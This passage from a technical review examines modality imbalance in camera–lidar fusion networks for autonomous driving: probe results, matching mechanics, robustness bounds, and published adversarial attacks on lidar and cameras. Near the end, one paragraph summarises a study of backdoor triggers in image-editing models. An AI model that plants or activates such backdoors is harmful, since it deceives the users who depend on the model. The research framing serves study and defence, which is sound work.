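| Map lines: MapTRv2 | mAP | 60.93 | 53.65 | 12% |
| Map lines: MapQR | mAP | 66.56 | 59.62 | 10% |
| Map grid: BEVFusion | mean IoU | 56.44 | 51.20 | 9% |
| Map grid: MapPrior | mean IoU | 56.56 | 51.34 | 9% |
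| Map grid: DifFUSER | mean IoU | 55.26 | 45.11 | 18% |
| Occupancy: CONet | IoU | 20.80 | 20.10 | 3% |
| Occupancy: CONet | mean IoU | 13.10 | 12.00 | 8% |

Every jointly trained camera branch scored below its separately trained counterpart, and in detection each lost about two thirds or more of its score. The lidar branches changed less; some improved and others declined. CMT's lidar branch rose from 61.64 to 61.88 mAP, while its camera branch lost 26 points. MapTRv2's lidar branch gained 3.33 points and HIMap's lost 0.71. In the two map-grid models, BEVFusion's lidar branch lost 2.40 points and MapPrior's lost 2.02.

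The smallest drops deserve some caution because two baselines of the same design can differ by nearly two points. For a later experiment, Liu and colleagues used a matched BEVFusion baseline whose camera branch scored 49.30 on the map grid, compared with 51.20 in the table. A drop of 0.70 in one occupancy model is therefore weak evidence, although the class-by-class score fell too. The drop may be small because the joint network reaches an IoU of only 25.3 on this task, which leaves more error for the camera branch to learn from, but one model is too few to test this explanation.

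In the probe, CMT's camera branch supports only 10.50 mAP, yet Park and colleagues' CMT scored 38.3 mAP with no lidar at all. The figures are compatible if UBD-Bench trained its CMT without randomly removing sensors. If it did remove them, the probe greatly understates what the camera branch can do with the decoder it trained with.

### Where in the branch the loss arises

Liu and colleagues looked for the damaged part of the camera branch by freezing the layers before a chosen boundary and retraining all the layers after it. They repeated this with the boundary moved progressively closer to the input, for both the jointly trained branch and the camera-only one. A camera branch begins with an image network called the *backbone*. A few layers called the *neck* then combine its features at several scales, and a BEV encoder places them on the overhead grid. The table gives mAP for BEVFusion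 on detection and for MapTR on map lines.

| Frozen part | Detection, trained alone | Detection, joint | Gap | Gap for map lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole branch | 33.47 | 11.58 | −21.89 | −10.67 |
| Backbone and neck | 34.43 | 15.11 | −19.32 | −7.78 |
| Backbone | 33.39 | 23.84 | −9.55 | −4.11 |
| Backbone without its last stage | 33.12 | 26.67 | −6.45 | −2.58 |
| Backbone without its last two stages | 29.22 | 27.51 | −1.71 | +0.40 |

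Training a new BEV encoder recovered little of the lost detection performance. Retraining the neck as well halved the gap, and the remaining 9.55 points must come from the frozen backbone, so the damage begins well before the step that assigns distances to image features.

The last row is unreliable because cutting the backbone that early also harms the camera-only reference, which falls from 45.07 to 26.09 on map lines. Liu and colleagues leave this position out of their comparison. The other rows show only roughly where the loss occurs, because a retrained module can partly compensate for poor features it receives. On the map grid, a gap of 2.14 points remained after the last backbone stage was retrained. The occupancy gap followed no clear trend. It was 0.70 IoU with the whole branch frozen, 0.20 with the backbone and neck frozen, and 1.20 with only the backbone frozen.

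### How matching can starve the camera

In some detectors, imbalance also arises through the assignment of training targets. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCF*, studied MV2DFusion, in which an image detector and a lidar detector each propose objects. Each proposal becomes an object query, and a shared decoder refines all the queries into boxes. They trained the system on clear daytime scenes from Singapore and then scored the two groups of queries separately. Queries that began as lidar proposals reached 67.75 mAP, while those that began as camera proposals reached 18.44 mAP.

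During training, the detector has to decide which query should learn from which real object. It uses *Hungarian matching*, which computes a cost $C(i,j)$ for every query $i$ and object $j$ from the errors in the predicted class and box. It then picks the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total cost:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{j} C\big(\pi(j),\, j\big),$$

where $\pi(j)$ is the query that object $j$ receives. A matched query learns to reproduce its object's class and box. In the usual set-up, an unmatched query learns to report that there is no object.

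Suppose a lidar query and a camera query lie near the same car, with matching costs of 0.2 and 1.8, and a second camera query is the only one near a pedestrian, with a cost of 1.5. The assignment with the lowest total cost matches the lidar query to the car and the second camera query to the pedestrian. Training then pushes the first camera query to predict "no object", even though it correctly located a car.

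Over 20 passes through the training data, an average sample gave 9.375 matches to lidar queries and 0.25 to camera queries, a ratio of 37.5 to 1. The imbalance reinforces itself, since camera queries with poor positions are rarely matched to objects and so get few examples from which to learn better positions. This mechanism differs from that of a shrinking shared error, because a camera query can go unmatched even while the detector's total error is large.

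The camera proposals were good except in their estimates of distance. Wu and colleagues projected the lidar detector's boxes onto the images and found that the image detector's own boxes scored higher there, in the training conditions as well as in rain, at night and in Boston. But within 40 metres, the matched camera queries misjudged depth by 1.78 metres on average, and by 3.01 metres in rain. A box displaced by 1.78 metres fails two of the four distance limits in the nuScenes score, so a camera query can recognise a car correctly and still score poorly.

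Two features of the experiment limit what the score of 18.44 can show about joint training. Wu and colleagues train the lidar proposal generator beforehand and freeze it while training the decoder, so lidar starts with an advantage that did not come from competition between the branches during joint training. The score is also for queries that began as camera queries, and the decoder lets these read lidar features, so it is not the score of a camera-only detector.

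### When the camera is the better sensor

Cameras do better alone than lidar at map segmentation, where a camera-only MapPrior scores 56.76 and a lidar-only one 52.41. In UBD-Bench, joint training still lowered the score of MapPrior's camera branch more, from 56.56 to 51.34, than that of its lidar branch, which fell from 47.69 to 45.67. The camera branch remained the stronger of the two, but its larger drop suggests that joint training did not simply favour the more informative sensor in this network.

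MapTRv2 is a clearer example of imbalance. Its camera branch scores 60.93 when trained alone and its lidar branch 58.53. After joint training, the camera branch drops to 53.65 and the lidar branch rises to 61.86. In HIMap, the camera and lidar branches score 64.41 and 65.08 when trained alone, but lidar leads by 7.2 points after joint training. Both results resemble the video results on UCF101, where two almost equally informative inputs also ended up with a large performance gap. They suggest that lidar features are easier to learn on these tasks even when they are not more useful overall.

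All three networks still benefit from using both sensors. The full MapTRv2 scores 72.28 with both, compared with 61.15 for the camera-only network and 59.49 for the lidar-only one. A fused network can therefore score well above either sensor alone even when its camera branch has lost 7 points.

### Networks that depend heavily on images

A few detectors depend strongly on their cameras. When Yu and colleagues removed every camera except the front one, MVX-Net fell from 61.0 to 17.5 mAP, while TransFusion lost only 2.5 points. Narrowing the lidar's view to 120 degrees lowered MVX-Net's score almost as much, to 17.6. MVX-Net attaches image features to lidar data early in the network, and it scores zero without lidar. It therefore relies on the two sensors more evenly than TransFusion does, but it cannot use either one as a backup for the other.

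In LiteFusion, Ren and colleagues reverse the usual arrangement by adding lidar to BEVFormer, a camera-only detector. The lidar supplies depth and position, without a separate 3D network to process the points. Their largest version scores 67.8 mAP with both sensors and 39.2 without lidar. Since it still finds many objects from images alone, its features cannot be mostly lidar features with a little colour added.

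Even so, adding lidar to a camera network seems to change what the cameras contribute. The medium-sized version is built on a BEVFormer that scores 41.9 alone. The fused network scores 62.3 with lidar and 36.1 when lidar is missing, 5.8 points below the original BEVFormer. Blank lidar features may account for some of that loss. Probing the camera features would show whether they had also become worse, as they did in UBD-Bench.

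### What each sensor can see alone

Judging whether a detector relies on the wrong sensor for an object requires knowing which sensor could have found it. Cao and colleagues compared two single-sensor detectors on nuScenes, and their results show this for each type of object. The table gives the percentage of real objects that each detector found and the percentage that only that detector found.

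| Object | Camera total | Lidar total | Camera only | Lidar only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 47.0 | 44.5 | 16.8 | 14.3 |
| Bicycle | 35.5 | 39.8 | 14.2 | 18.5 |
| Pedestrian | 42.1 | 49.2 | 13.7 | 20.8 |
| Car | 57.4 | 71.7 | 5.3 | 19.6 |
| Truck | 49.4 | 70.7 | 2.9 | 24.2 |

Small objects are the most likely to be detected only by the camera. Under the rules that Cao and colleagues extracted, a cone or pedestrian that returned fewer than five lidar points had a 54 to 67 per cent chance of being found only by the camera detector. Trucks are large enough to keep returning points at long range, where often only the lidar detects them.

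Lidar's lead in the share of objects found also varied with direction. It was 7 percentage points in front of the vehicle and 20 behind it, possibly because the rear camera's wider lens spreads its pixels over a larger area.

With the weakest of three camera detectors, the camera-only share fell from 13.7 to 6.4 per cent for pedestrians and to 2.6 per cent for cars. The share was also higher for pedestrians than for cars on two other datasets, KITTI and Waymo, so the pattern by object type is better supported than the individual figures.

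These results describe the information available to two separate detectors, and a fused network could rely on its sensors quite differently. Luo and colleagues provide some evidence on this, listing BEVFusion's average precision by class with lidar alone and with both sensors. Adding cameras raised the score by 9.0 points for bicycles, 6.8 for motorcycles and 6.3 for traffic cones, but only 3.6 for trucks and 2.3 for cars. The fused network gains most on several kinds of small object, roughly where the camera can add information. Pedestrians are an exception, with a gain of 1.6, although their lidar-only score was already 86.6.

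This makes it unlikely that BEVFusion ignores its cameras, but it may still not get all it could from them. Cao and colleagues gave four pretrained detectors a map of where each sensor tends to be reliable, and their mAP rose by 0.1 to 1.3 points. Further training without the map accounted for 0.3 of BEVFusion's 1.1-point rise.

### Is a weaker camera branch a sensible division of labour?

One objection to the probe results is that a low score may be harmless, because a camera branch can reasonably specialise in recognising objects and leave distance estimation to lidar.

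The pattern across tasks partly supports this. The largest losses, of 65 and 71 per cent, are in 3D detection, where a camera has to estimate the distance to every object. Losses for maps are mostly around 10 or 20 per cent. Road markings lie on the ground, so a camera at a known height can locate them far more easily. One would expect roughly this pattern if much of what the branch stops learning is how to estimate distance.

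The layer-by-layer results are harder to interpret because they fit both a camera branch that has specialised and one that has learned poorly. If the branch had only come to depend on lidar for placing features, its image features might still be good, and training a new BEV encoder could restore its score. In BEVFusion, a new encoder raised the score only from 11.58 to 15.11, which suggests damage in the earlier layers. But specialisation could also cause that damage. An encoder can estimate distance only from cues in the image features, and a backbone may not preserve those cues if lidar supplied the distances during training.

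Strengthening the camera branch is a better test, since a network that already combined its sensors ideally should gain nothing. Liu and colleagues trained joint networks with an extra loss that made their camera features more like those of a camera-only network. In detection, BEVFusion's camera branch rose from 12.06 to 32.48 mAP, close to its score when trained alone. The complete networks improved on all four tasks. MapTR gained 2.52 mAP, and CONet gained 4.00 in IoU and 0.80 in mean IoU. The complete BEVFusion network gained only 0.62 on the map-grid task, although its camera branch gained 6.16.

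These gains count against the objection, at least in its strong form. The original networks were not using their cameras as well as they could, even with lidar working normally. However, CONet's full IoU improved by more than its camera branch did, which suggests that the extra loss may also help in other ways, perhaps by making the features easier to fuse. A control with an equally strong extra loss but a poor camera teacher would help separate these other effects from the benefit of a better camera branch.

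Luo and colleagues' results suggest that part of the problem is slow learning. After six passes through the data, their BEVFusion baseline reached 64.7 mAP, the same as the fully trained lidar-only network. Giving the camera branch its own detection loss raised this to 68.7, about what ordinary joint training reaches after 20 passes. Most of this gain could therefore come from faster learning. With three further changes, the six-pass network reached 69.7, 1.2 points above the fully trained baseline, so imbalance lowers accuracy modestly on ordinary nuScenes scenes. The score may understate this effect, because nuScenes does not count objects that returned no lidar or radar signal.

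The objection is strongest when the test conditions match the training data. When Wu and colleagues changed MV2DFusion's training to strengthen the camera queries, its score on clear daytime scenes in Singapore went from 68.4 to 68.2 mAP, so by that measure the original imbalance had not hurt performance. The same changes raised the score from 41.9 to 44.7 in rain, from 42.9 to 44.2 at night and from 47.4 to 50.6 in Boston. Some of these gains may come from training on partly masked inputs, which was one of the changes, rather than from better balance.

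When Wu and colleagues trained their improved network on the standard nuScenes training set, which covers a wider range of conditions, it scored 72.9 in rain. The earlier low score therefore does not mean that rain leaves the sensors with too little information. A camera branch that contributes little may be good enough on familiar roads but still leave the detector poorly prepared for conditions missing from its training data.

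## Whether over-reliance creates a single point of failure

If a detector takes most of its evidence from lidar, an attacker who can alter the lidar data may not need to touch the cameras. The lidar would then be a *single point of failure*, a sensor whose corruption alone is enough to make the fused output wrong. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The network's output depends mainly on one sensor.
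2. An attacker can alter the data from that sensor.
3. The network has learned too little from the other sensor for it to outvote the corrupted one.
4. Corrupting one sensor is therefore enough.

Camera-lidar detectors often meet the first and third premises, and many score close to zero without lidar. The second premise is about equipment and access, not training.

Heavy reliance on one sensor can expose a network to attack even when the network has no imbalance and the reliance is justified. In the earlier example with two distance sensors, the best possible weights when nobody interferes were 0.9 and 0.1. With those weights, an attacker who shifts the first sensor's reading by 10 metres shifts the combined estimate by 9 metres.

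The other sensor may be a weak point too. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of corrupting each of two sensors, independently. If the detector fails only when both are corrupted, the attack works 1 per cent of the time. If corrupting either one is enough, the attack works 19 per cent of the time, which makes the detector easier to attack than one with a single sensor.

### A bound on the perturbation needed

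Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-Modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, give a formal version of the argument for a late-fusion classifier. Each branch turns its input $x_m$ into a feature vector $\phi_m(x_m)$, and a linear layer adds up the evidence for each class $k$:

$$h_k = W_k^{(1)}\phi_1(x_1) + W_k^{(2)}\phi_2(x_2) + b_k .$$

The $W_k^{(m)}$ are weights and $b_k$ is a constant. For the correct class $y$ and a rival class $j$, three quantities describe each modality.

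The *margin* is the distance of the feature vector from the boundary at which modality $m$ favours neither class:

$$\zeta_m = \frac{(W_y^{(m)}-W_j^{(m)})\,\phi_m(x_m)}{\|W_y^{(m)}-W_j^{(m)}\|} .$$

The margin is positive if the modality favours the correct class and negative if it favours the rival. The *weight* $c_m = \|W_y^{(m)}-W_j^{(m)}\|$ determines how much a given margin adds to the final score. The *rate of change* $\tau_m$ is a Lipschitz constant, so changing the input by a distance $d$ changes the margin by at most $\tau_m d$.

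With $\beta = b_y - b_j$, the correct class leads its rival by

$$G = c_1\zeta_1 + c_2\zeta_2 + \beta .$$

An attacker who wants the network to prefer the rival has to bring $G$ down to zero. If the attacker changes the two inputs by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, modality $m$'s margin falls by at most $\tau_m\|\delta_m\|$, and its contribution to the lead by at most $c_m\tau_m\|\delta_m\|$. A successful attack therefore has to satisfy

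$$G \;\le\; c_1\tau_1\|\delta_1\| + c_2\tau_2\|\delta_2\| .$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most $\sqrt{(c_1\tau_1)^2+(c_2\tau_2)^2}$ times the size of the whole perturbation $\delta$. Dividing gives the bound:

$$\|\delta\| \;\ge\; \frac{c_1\zeta_1 + c_2\zeta_2 + \beta}{\sqrt{(c_1\tau_1)^2+(c_2\tau_2)^2}} .$$

If the attacker changes only modality 1, then $\delta_2$ is zero and the bound becomes

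$$\|\delta_1\| \;\ge\; \frac{c_1\zeta_1 + c_2\zeta_2 + \beta}{c_1\tau_1} .$$

No smaller change can make the network prefer class $j$. A guarantee against every wrong answer uses the smallest value over all rival classes.

The product $c_m\tau_m$ is the modality's vulnerability indicator. Attacks on either modality must overcome the same total lead, so the indicator alone determines which modality has the lower bound.

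Yang and colleagues argue that over-reliance weakens a network in two ways. The preferred modality gets a larger weight, which raises that modality's indicator. The neglected branch also learns only a small margin, which reduces the total lead and so lowers the bound for attacks on either modality. This second effect matches the premise about outvoting.

### When the less used sensor is the weak point

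In this invented example, $\beta = 0$, lidar has a weight of 3 and a margin of 1, and the camera has a weight of 1 and a margin of 0.5. The total lead is therefore $3\times 1 + 1\times 0.5 = 3.5$.

| | Lidar | Camera | Camera with a faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $c$ | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Margin | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rate of change $\tau$ | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Indicator $c\tau$ | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Bound | 0.58 | 1.75 | 0.44 |

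When both sensors have a rate of 2, the lidar has the lower bound, as the argument implies. An attacker who alters both inputs needs a total change of at least 0.55, compared with 0.58 for lidar alone, so attacking the camera as well gains almost nothing.

If the camera's rate rises to 8, its bound falls to 0.44. The network still relies mostly on lidar, but the camera is now the weaker point because lidar's bound is still 0.58. The two are equally weak when the camera's rate is 6, three times lidar's rate, because lidar has three times the camera's weight. In general, the less used sensor has the lower bound if its rate exceeds the other sensor's by a larger factor than the other sensor's weight exceeds its own.

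A better-trained camera branch would help against an attack on lidar. Raising the camera's margin from 0.5 to 3, with everything else unchanged, would increase the total lead to 6 and lidar's bound to 1. But the camera still would not be guaranteed to outweigh the lidar. Because the fusion layer adds up evidence, a large enough change to either input can reverse the answer unless something limits how far one branch's margin can fall.

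The formulas so far assume each margin depends on only one input. In an intermediate-fusion network, altering the lidar data can also change the camera's margin. Yang and colleagues extend the bound to this case by adding these cross-effects to the denominator. If the camera's margin in the example responded to lidar at a rate of 4, lidar's indicator would rise from 6 to 10 and its bound would fall to 0.35. A similar effect could occur in detectors that use lidar to choose where to sample image features, since bad lidar data would also degrade the camera's evidence.

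### Attacks on sound and video

Yang and colleagues tested their explanation on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of about 22,000 ten-second clips of 31 kinds of human action. They attacked one modality at a time, with the same numerical limit on the size of the change, and also measured accuracy with each modality missing. The table gives the jointly trained network's accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, under the stronger of their two attacks.

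| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean clips | 0.643 |
| Video attacked | 0.616 |
| Audio attacked | 0.110 |
| Video missing | 0.480 |
| Audio missing | 0.230 |

The network relies more on audio than on video, and attacking the audio nearly disables it, while attacking the video has little effect. Audio attacks also did more damage than video attacks in the rebalanced and adversarially trained networks. A Transformer trained on VGG-Sound followed the same pattern, with an accuracy of 0.431 under video attack and 0.228 under audio attack.

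This is what the argument predicts, but reliance seems to explain only part of the gap. Removing the audio lowered accuracy by 0.413 and removing the video lowered it by 0.163, a ratio of about 2.5. Attacking the audio lowered accuracy by 0.533 and attacking the video lowered it by 0.027, a ratio of about 20. The audio branch may simply react more sharply to small changes, or the same attack limit may allow a more damaging change to a sound recording than to video frames. The paper reports a higher vulnerability indicator for audio, but the indicator combines weight and rate, so it does not show how much of the difference comes from reliance.

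The audio attack was also worse than having no audio. An altered input can give the network strong evidence for the wrong answer, rather than just depriving it of evidence as a missing input does.

Attacking even a modality that a network barely uses can lower its accuracy. In another of their experiments, a network classified dishes from a photograph and a text with an accuracy of 0.822. It depended almost entirely on the text, since accuracy fell to 0.050 without the text but only to 0.783 without the photograph. Attacking the photograph lowered accuracy to 0.728, more than twice the drop caused by removing it. They did not run the same attacks on the text, because these attacks make small continuous changes and words are discrete.

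### Attacks on the dominant sensor

Attacks on lidar alone can defeat camera–lidar fusion. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) made real obstacles disappear from lidar data and tested three fusion systems: Frustum-ConvNet, AVOD and the fusion module of Autoware, an open-source driving platform. The systems' obstacle detection rates fell by 43 to 76 per cent. Autoware's module failed when the attack removed all of the target's points.

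The study also supports the premise that attackers can reach the sensor. In trials with a car moving at 5 kilometres per hour, the attack had a 92.7 per cent success rate in removing 90 per cent of an obstacle's points. But a vehicle may be able to detect such tampering before the data reaches the fusion network. One of the paper's two proposed checks detected every attack in its tests and raised a false alarm in 0.02 per cent of normal cases.

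These results show that corrupting lidar can be enough to make a detector fail, but they are weaker evidence that imbalanced training causes the failure. Frustum-ConvNet, for example, uses the image to select a region and then computes the box from the lidar points inside it. If those points are missing, even a perfectly trained image branch cannot replace them. This reliance on lidar comes from the design, as it does in the detectors that use lidar to look up image features.

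The same caution applies to an attack by Hallyburton and colleagues (2022) on Baidu's Apollo driving software, which also altered only lidar data. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, suggest that the attack worked because Apollo gives lidar results more weight. This weighting does not come from joint training, because Apollo merges the results of separate detectors. The attack therefore supports the link between reliance and vulnerability, but it is not evidence about the greedy learning that produces reliance in a jointly trained network.

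In camera–radar fusion, the camera is usually the dominant sensor, because radar returns only a few points per scene. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, corrupted one sensor at a time in two object detectors and three networks that estimate depth. Heavily blurring the front camera's images lowered mean average precision (mAP, on a scale from 0 to 1) by about a quarter in both detectors, from 0.363 to 0.272 in RADIANT and from 0.473 to 0.353 in CRN. Adding errors of 200 per cent to the radar's distances lowered mAP by only 4 and 8 per cent.

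The depth networks showed a larger contrast. In the network most sensitive to blur, the average error rose from 2.04 to 10.53 when Zhou and colleagues blurred the images, but only to 2.31 when they corrupted the radar distances.

The results are again in the direction that the single-point argument predicts. However, the paper infers the networks' reliance on the camera from their design and from these same results, so it cannot also confirm that reliance predicts the damage. The corruptions, such as blur, missing radar points and false targets, were generic and not tuned to the networks. There is also no common scale for comparing a blurred image with a wrong distance.

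Radar appears robust partly because the detectors tend to propose objects from the images and keep only the radar points that match a proposal, which discards many false points before fusion. The scores may also understate the damage from corrupted camera images. Under nearly every kind of strong image corruption, RADIANT's score settled at about 0.27 and CRN's at about 0.35, perhaps because the detectors still found objects in the unaltered views from the other cameras.

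### Attacks on the camera alone

Cheng and colleagues attacked six camera–lidar detectors through the cameras only. They chose the camera because it matters less to these detectors and is cheaper to attack. For the results in the table, they digitally inserted patterns into recorded nuScenes images. In one test, the pattern appeared to lie on the road in front of a stationary vehicle. In another, a smaller pattern covered part of a target vehicle. All values in the table range from 0 to 1, and the target's score is the detector's average confidence that the target is there.

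| Detector | mAP, clean | mAP, pattern on road | Target's score, clean | Target's score, pattern on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (Liang) | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion (Liu) | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
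| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

The pattern on the road cut the mAP of Liang and colleagues' BEVFusion from 0.824 to 0.353. It also harmed Liu and colleagues' version but did not affect the other four fusion detectors. The pattern on the target worked against all six, lowering the target's average score from 0.728 to 0.156. Since the tests counted a detection as valid only at a score of 0.3 or more, the target would usually have been missing from the output. The detectors still found the other objects in the scene just as well as before.

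Lidar gave the target little protection. The target's score fell by 79 per cent on average with the fusion detectors, not much less than the 90 per cent drop with BEVFormer, which uses no lidar. The lidar data still contained the vehicle's true shape and position, and detectors that use lidar alone do well on nuScenes. Yet the stronger sensor did not compensate for the weaker one, a result that the single-point argument does not account for.

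The road-pattern results come from a single driving scene, recorded while the vehicle waited at a traffic light, and the target-pattern results come from a single target vehicle. In further tests on Liang and colleagues' BEVFusion, a road pattern reduced the detector's mAP by 59 to 71 per cent at distances of 7 to 9 metres, but had almost no effect at 10 metres.

Cheng and colleagues also photographed three pedestrians near a printed pattern and replaced the front-camera images in a nuScenes recording with the photographs. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The printed pattern and the camera were real, but the lidar data came from the original recording, and no vehicle drove past the pattern.

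### Comparing both sensors in one detector

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) compared attacks through the camera and the lidar on MMF, a detection network that fuses the two. They simulated an object on the roof of another vehicle, visible to both sensors, and optimised its shape and colours against the lidar branch, the image branch or both. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the vehicle or reported something that was not there. The table gives success rates in per cent on two driving datasets.

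| Detector and attack | KITTI | Xenith |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion, random object | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Fusion, optimised against lidar | 10.1 | 15.3 |
| Fusion, optimised against images | 28.4 | 49.6 |
| Fusion, optimised against both | 34.7 | 49.8 |
| Lidar-only detector, optimised against lidar | 33.2 | 32.6 |

An object optimised to attack lidar was only slightly more effective against the fusion detector than a random object, while one optimised to attack images was much more effective. On the Xenith dataset, optimising against lidar as well as images made the attack almost no stronger. Tu and colleagues conclude that attacks succeed mainly because image features are easy to corrupt.

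Adding a camera to the lidar-only detector reduced the success rate of lidar attacks from about 33 per cent to 10 or 15 per cent. But attackers can also target the camera. If they attack both sensors, the fusion detector is about as vulnerable as the lidar-only one on KITTI and considerably more vulnerable on Xenith.

The comparison is not entirely even, because a roof object gives an attacker more control over the image than over the lidar data. The object can have almost any colour pattern, but in these simulations lidar registers only its shape, which must fit within a small box. The rates therefore apply to attacks with this kind of object, and an attacker who can delete lidar points directly might get the opposite result. Tu and colleagues also did not measure how much MMF relies on each sensor, so their results don't show whether it relied less on the camera.

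Some of the failures have another cause. The object sometimes made the detector report vehicles far away from it, where there was nothing. A distant lidar point and a pixel on the nearby object can lie along almost the same line of sight, so the fusion step may attach the object's image features to the distant point. A network could make this alignment error even if it had learned equally well from both sensors.

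### How the bound fits both kinds of attack

The bound can explain why attacks succeed through either sensor. The lidar's large weight gives it a high vulnerability indicator even if its margin changes slowly. The camera has a smaller weight, but its indicator can be just as high if small pixel changes move its margin quickly. Cheng and colleagues describe the weakest link as the most vulnerable modality, which need not be the most important one. A detector can also have low bounds for both sensors, which would give it two points of failure.

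The difference between the two BEVFusion networks and the other detectors fits this explanation. Both BEVFusion networks use a Swin Transformer, which combines information from across the image, so a pattern on the road can affect the features of objects far from it in the image. TransFusion, DeepInteraction and UVTR use a ResNet, whose small filters keep most effects local.

When Cheng and colleagues retrained Liu and colleagues' BEVFusion with a ResNet as its image network, the sensitive parts of the image shrank mostly to the objects themselves. This suggests that the image network has a large effect on how vulnerable the camera is, regardless of how much the detector relies on each sensor. However, they compared sensitivity maps and did not report attack results for the retrained detector.

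The bound fits both kinds of attack, but it only explains the results after the fact. Any sensor can be the weak point if its rate of change is high enough, and neither the lidar nor the camera experiments measured that rate. Predicting the results would require estimating each sensor's weight and rate before running the attacks, and Yang and colleagues note that computing the rate is demanding even for their classifiers.

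### What the bound leaves out

The result is a lower bound, so smaller changes are guaranteed to fail, but larger ones may fail too. The rate $\tau$ describes the worst case, and a branch may react much less sharply to the current input. In the example with the faster camera rate, suppose that the camera's margin changes at a rate of 8 only for a few unusual images and at a rate of 1 near the current one. An attack through the camera would then need a change of about 3.5, eight times the bound. If lidar did react at its worst-case rate, an attack on it would need a change of only 0.58, so lidar would be easier to attack even though the camera has the lower bound.

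A single norm also does not give a meaningful comparison between changes to pixels and changes to lidar points. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 256-by-704-pixel image by 1/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 2.9, which nobody would notice. A perturbation with the same norm could move one lidar point by 2.9 metres.

The result depends on the units, as gradient sensitivity does. If the same pixels run from 0 to 255, the camera's bound in the example rises from 0.44 to about 112, and lidar becomes the weaker point again. This framework can't measure the size of an attack that deletes lidar points, because it requires the altered input to have as many numbers as the original.

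The bound is harder to apply to detection because it concerns a switch between two classes, while a detector can also put a box in the wrong place or report an object that does not exist. For example, a driving system may badly misjudge an object's distance while classifying it correctly.

What an attack costs is missing as well. One could include it by giving each unit of change to sensor $m$ a price $k_m$, so that an attack on that sensor costs at least

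$$k_m\,\frac{G}{c_m\tau_m} .$$

With the original rates, the bounds are 0.58 for lidar and 1.75 for the camera. If changing the lidar data takes five times as much effort per unit as changing the camera data, the minimum effort is 2.9 for lidar and 1.75 for the camera, and a rational attacker might choose the camera even though the network relies on it less.

A camera attack may be cheap to carry out but difficult to prepare. A printed pattern costs little, whereas the lidar attacks need specialised equipment. However, Cheng and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole fusion model, while the lidar attack in *You Can't See Me* needs no access to the detector's output. The object that Tu and colleagues designed also lost much of its effect when they moved it between datasets, with success rates of 17 and 18 per cent, compared with 50 and 35 per cent on the datasets they had designed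 it for.

### Reliance and attack success in the same network

A direct test of the single-point-of-failure argument would measure reliance and attack success in the same networks. The Kinetics-Sounds experiment does this for one pair of modalities, and the same modality matters more by both measures. Cheng and colleagues provide a partial test for driving. When they added random noise to one sensor's data at a time, their fusion detectors lost much more accuracy with noisy lidar than with noisy camera data. The same kind of detector was still easy to attack through its cameras. They ran no comparable attack on lidar, so their results show that the less used sensor can be a weak point, but not that it is the weakest.

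Park and colleagues had earlier measured the share of mAP that four of these detectors lose when all the camera images are black. If reliance determined vulnerability, the detectors that lose the most should also be the easiest to attack through the cameras.

| Detector | mAP lost with black images | Target's score lost, pattern on target | mAP lost, pattern on road |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 8% | 89% | 0% |
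| BEVFusion (Liu) | 14% | 69% | 38% |
| BEVFusion (Liang) | 17% | 76% | 57% |
| DeepInteraction | 23% | 83% | 0% |

Among these four detectors, how much a detector depends on its cameras is a poor predictor of how easily an attacker can exploit them. TransFusion depends on its cameras least, but its score for the target fell by the largest share. DeepInteraction depends on them most, and the attack pattern on the road had no effect on it. Four detectors are too few for a firm conclusion, especially since the attack results come from single scenes and the reliance figures from a much larger set.

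Liang and colleagues' BEVFusion also lost over three times as much mAP to the road pattern as to black images. The scenes differ, so the exact ratio means little, but a gap this large suggests that a detector may perform better with no camera than with a misleading one, as the food classifier did with its photographs. A removal test can therefore miss the harm that a misleading sensor could cause.

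Outside driving, *When One Modality Rules Them All* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each modality contributes to a backdoor attack on image-editing models. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and can later activate with a trigger. The researchers placed triggers in both the text instruction and the image, and used Shapley values to divide the effect between them. In one setting, the text trigger contributed 0.9532 and the image trigger 0.0045. Text dominated in all 18 settings tested, and using both triggers together never added anything beyond their separate effects.

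An attacker could therefore ignore the image and use the text alone. One modality clearly controls the outcome of this attack, but the reliance is in how the model responds to triggers. The model might use text and images much more evenly in ordinary editing, so the result doesn't show that the backdoor depends on text because the model already preferred it.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists the fragility of multimodal fusion among the field's overlooked problems. A broader comparison could build on the benchmark in *Unity is Strength?* (2024), which covers five kinds of lidar attack and six kinds of camera attack on seven fusion detectors and five single-sensor ones. Researchers could measure how much each fusion detector relies on each sensor, then check whether attacks on the sensor it favours do the most damage. Detectors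 that differ in reliance usually differ in architecture too, so a stronger test would change the balance between sensors within one architecture and repeat the attacks.

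## Rebalancing training through gradients and losses

Most rebalancing methods change how the network learns and leave its design largely alone. They weight the losses, scale the gradients, train the branches at different times, or add terms that reward the use of every modality. Researchers developed nearly all of them for classification, often of video with sound.

### Weighting losses by how much they overfit

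Wang and colleagues based a training method, *Gradient-Blending*, on their overfitting-to-generalization ratio. Each branch gets its own output module and loss, alongside the joint output, and training minimizes a weighted sum of all the losses.

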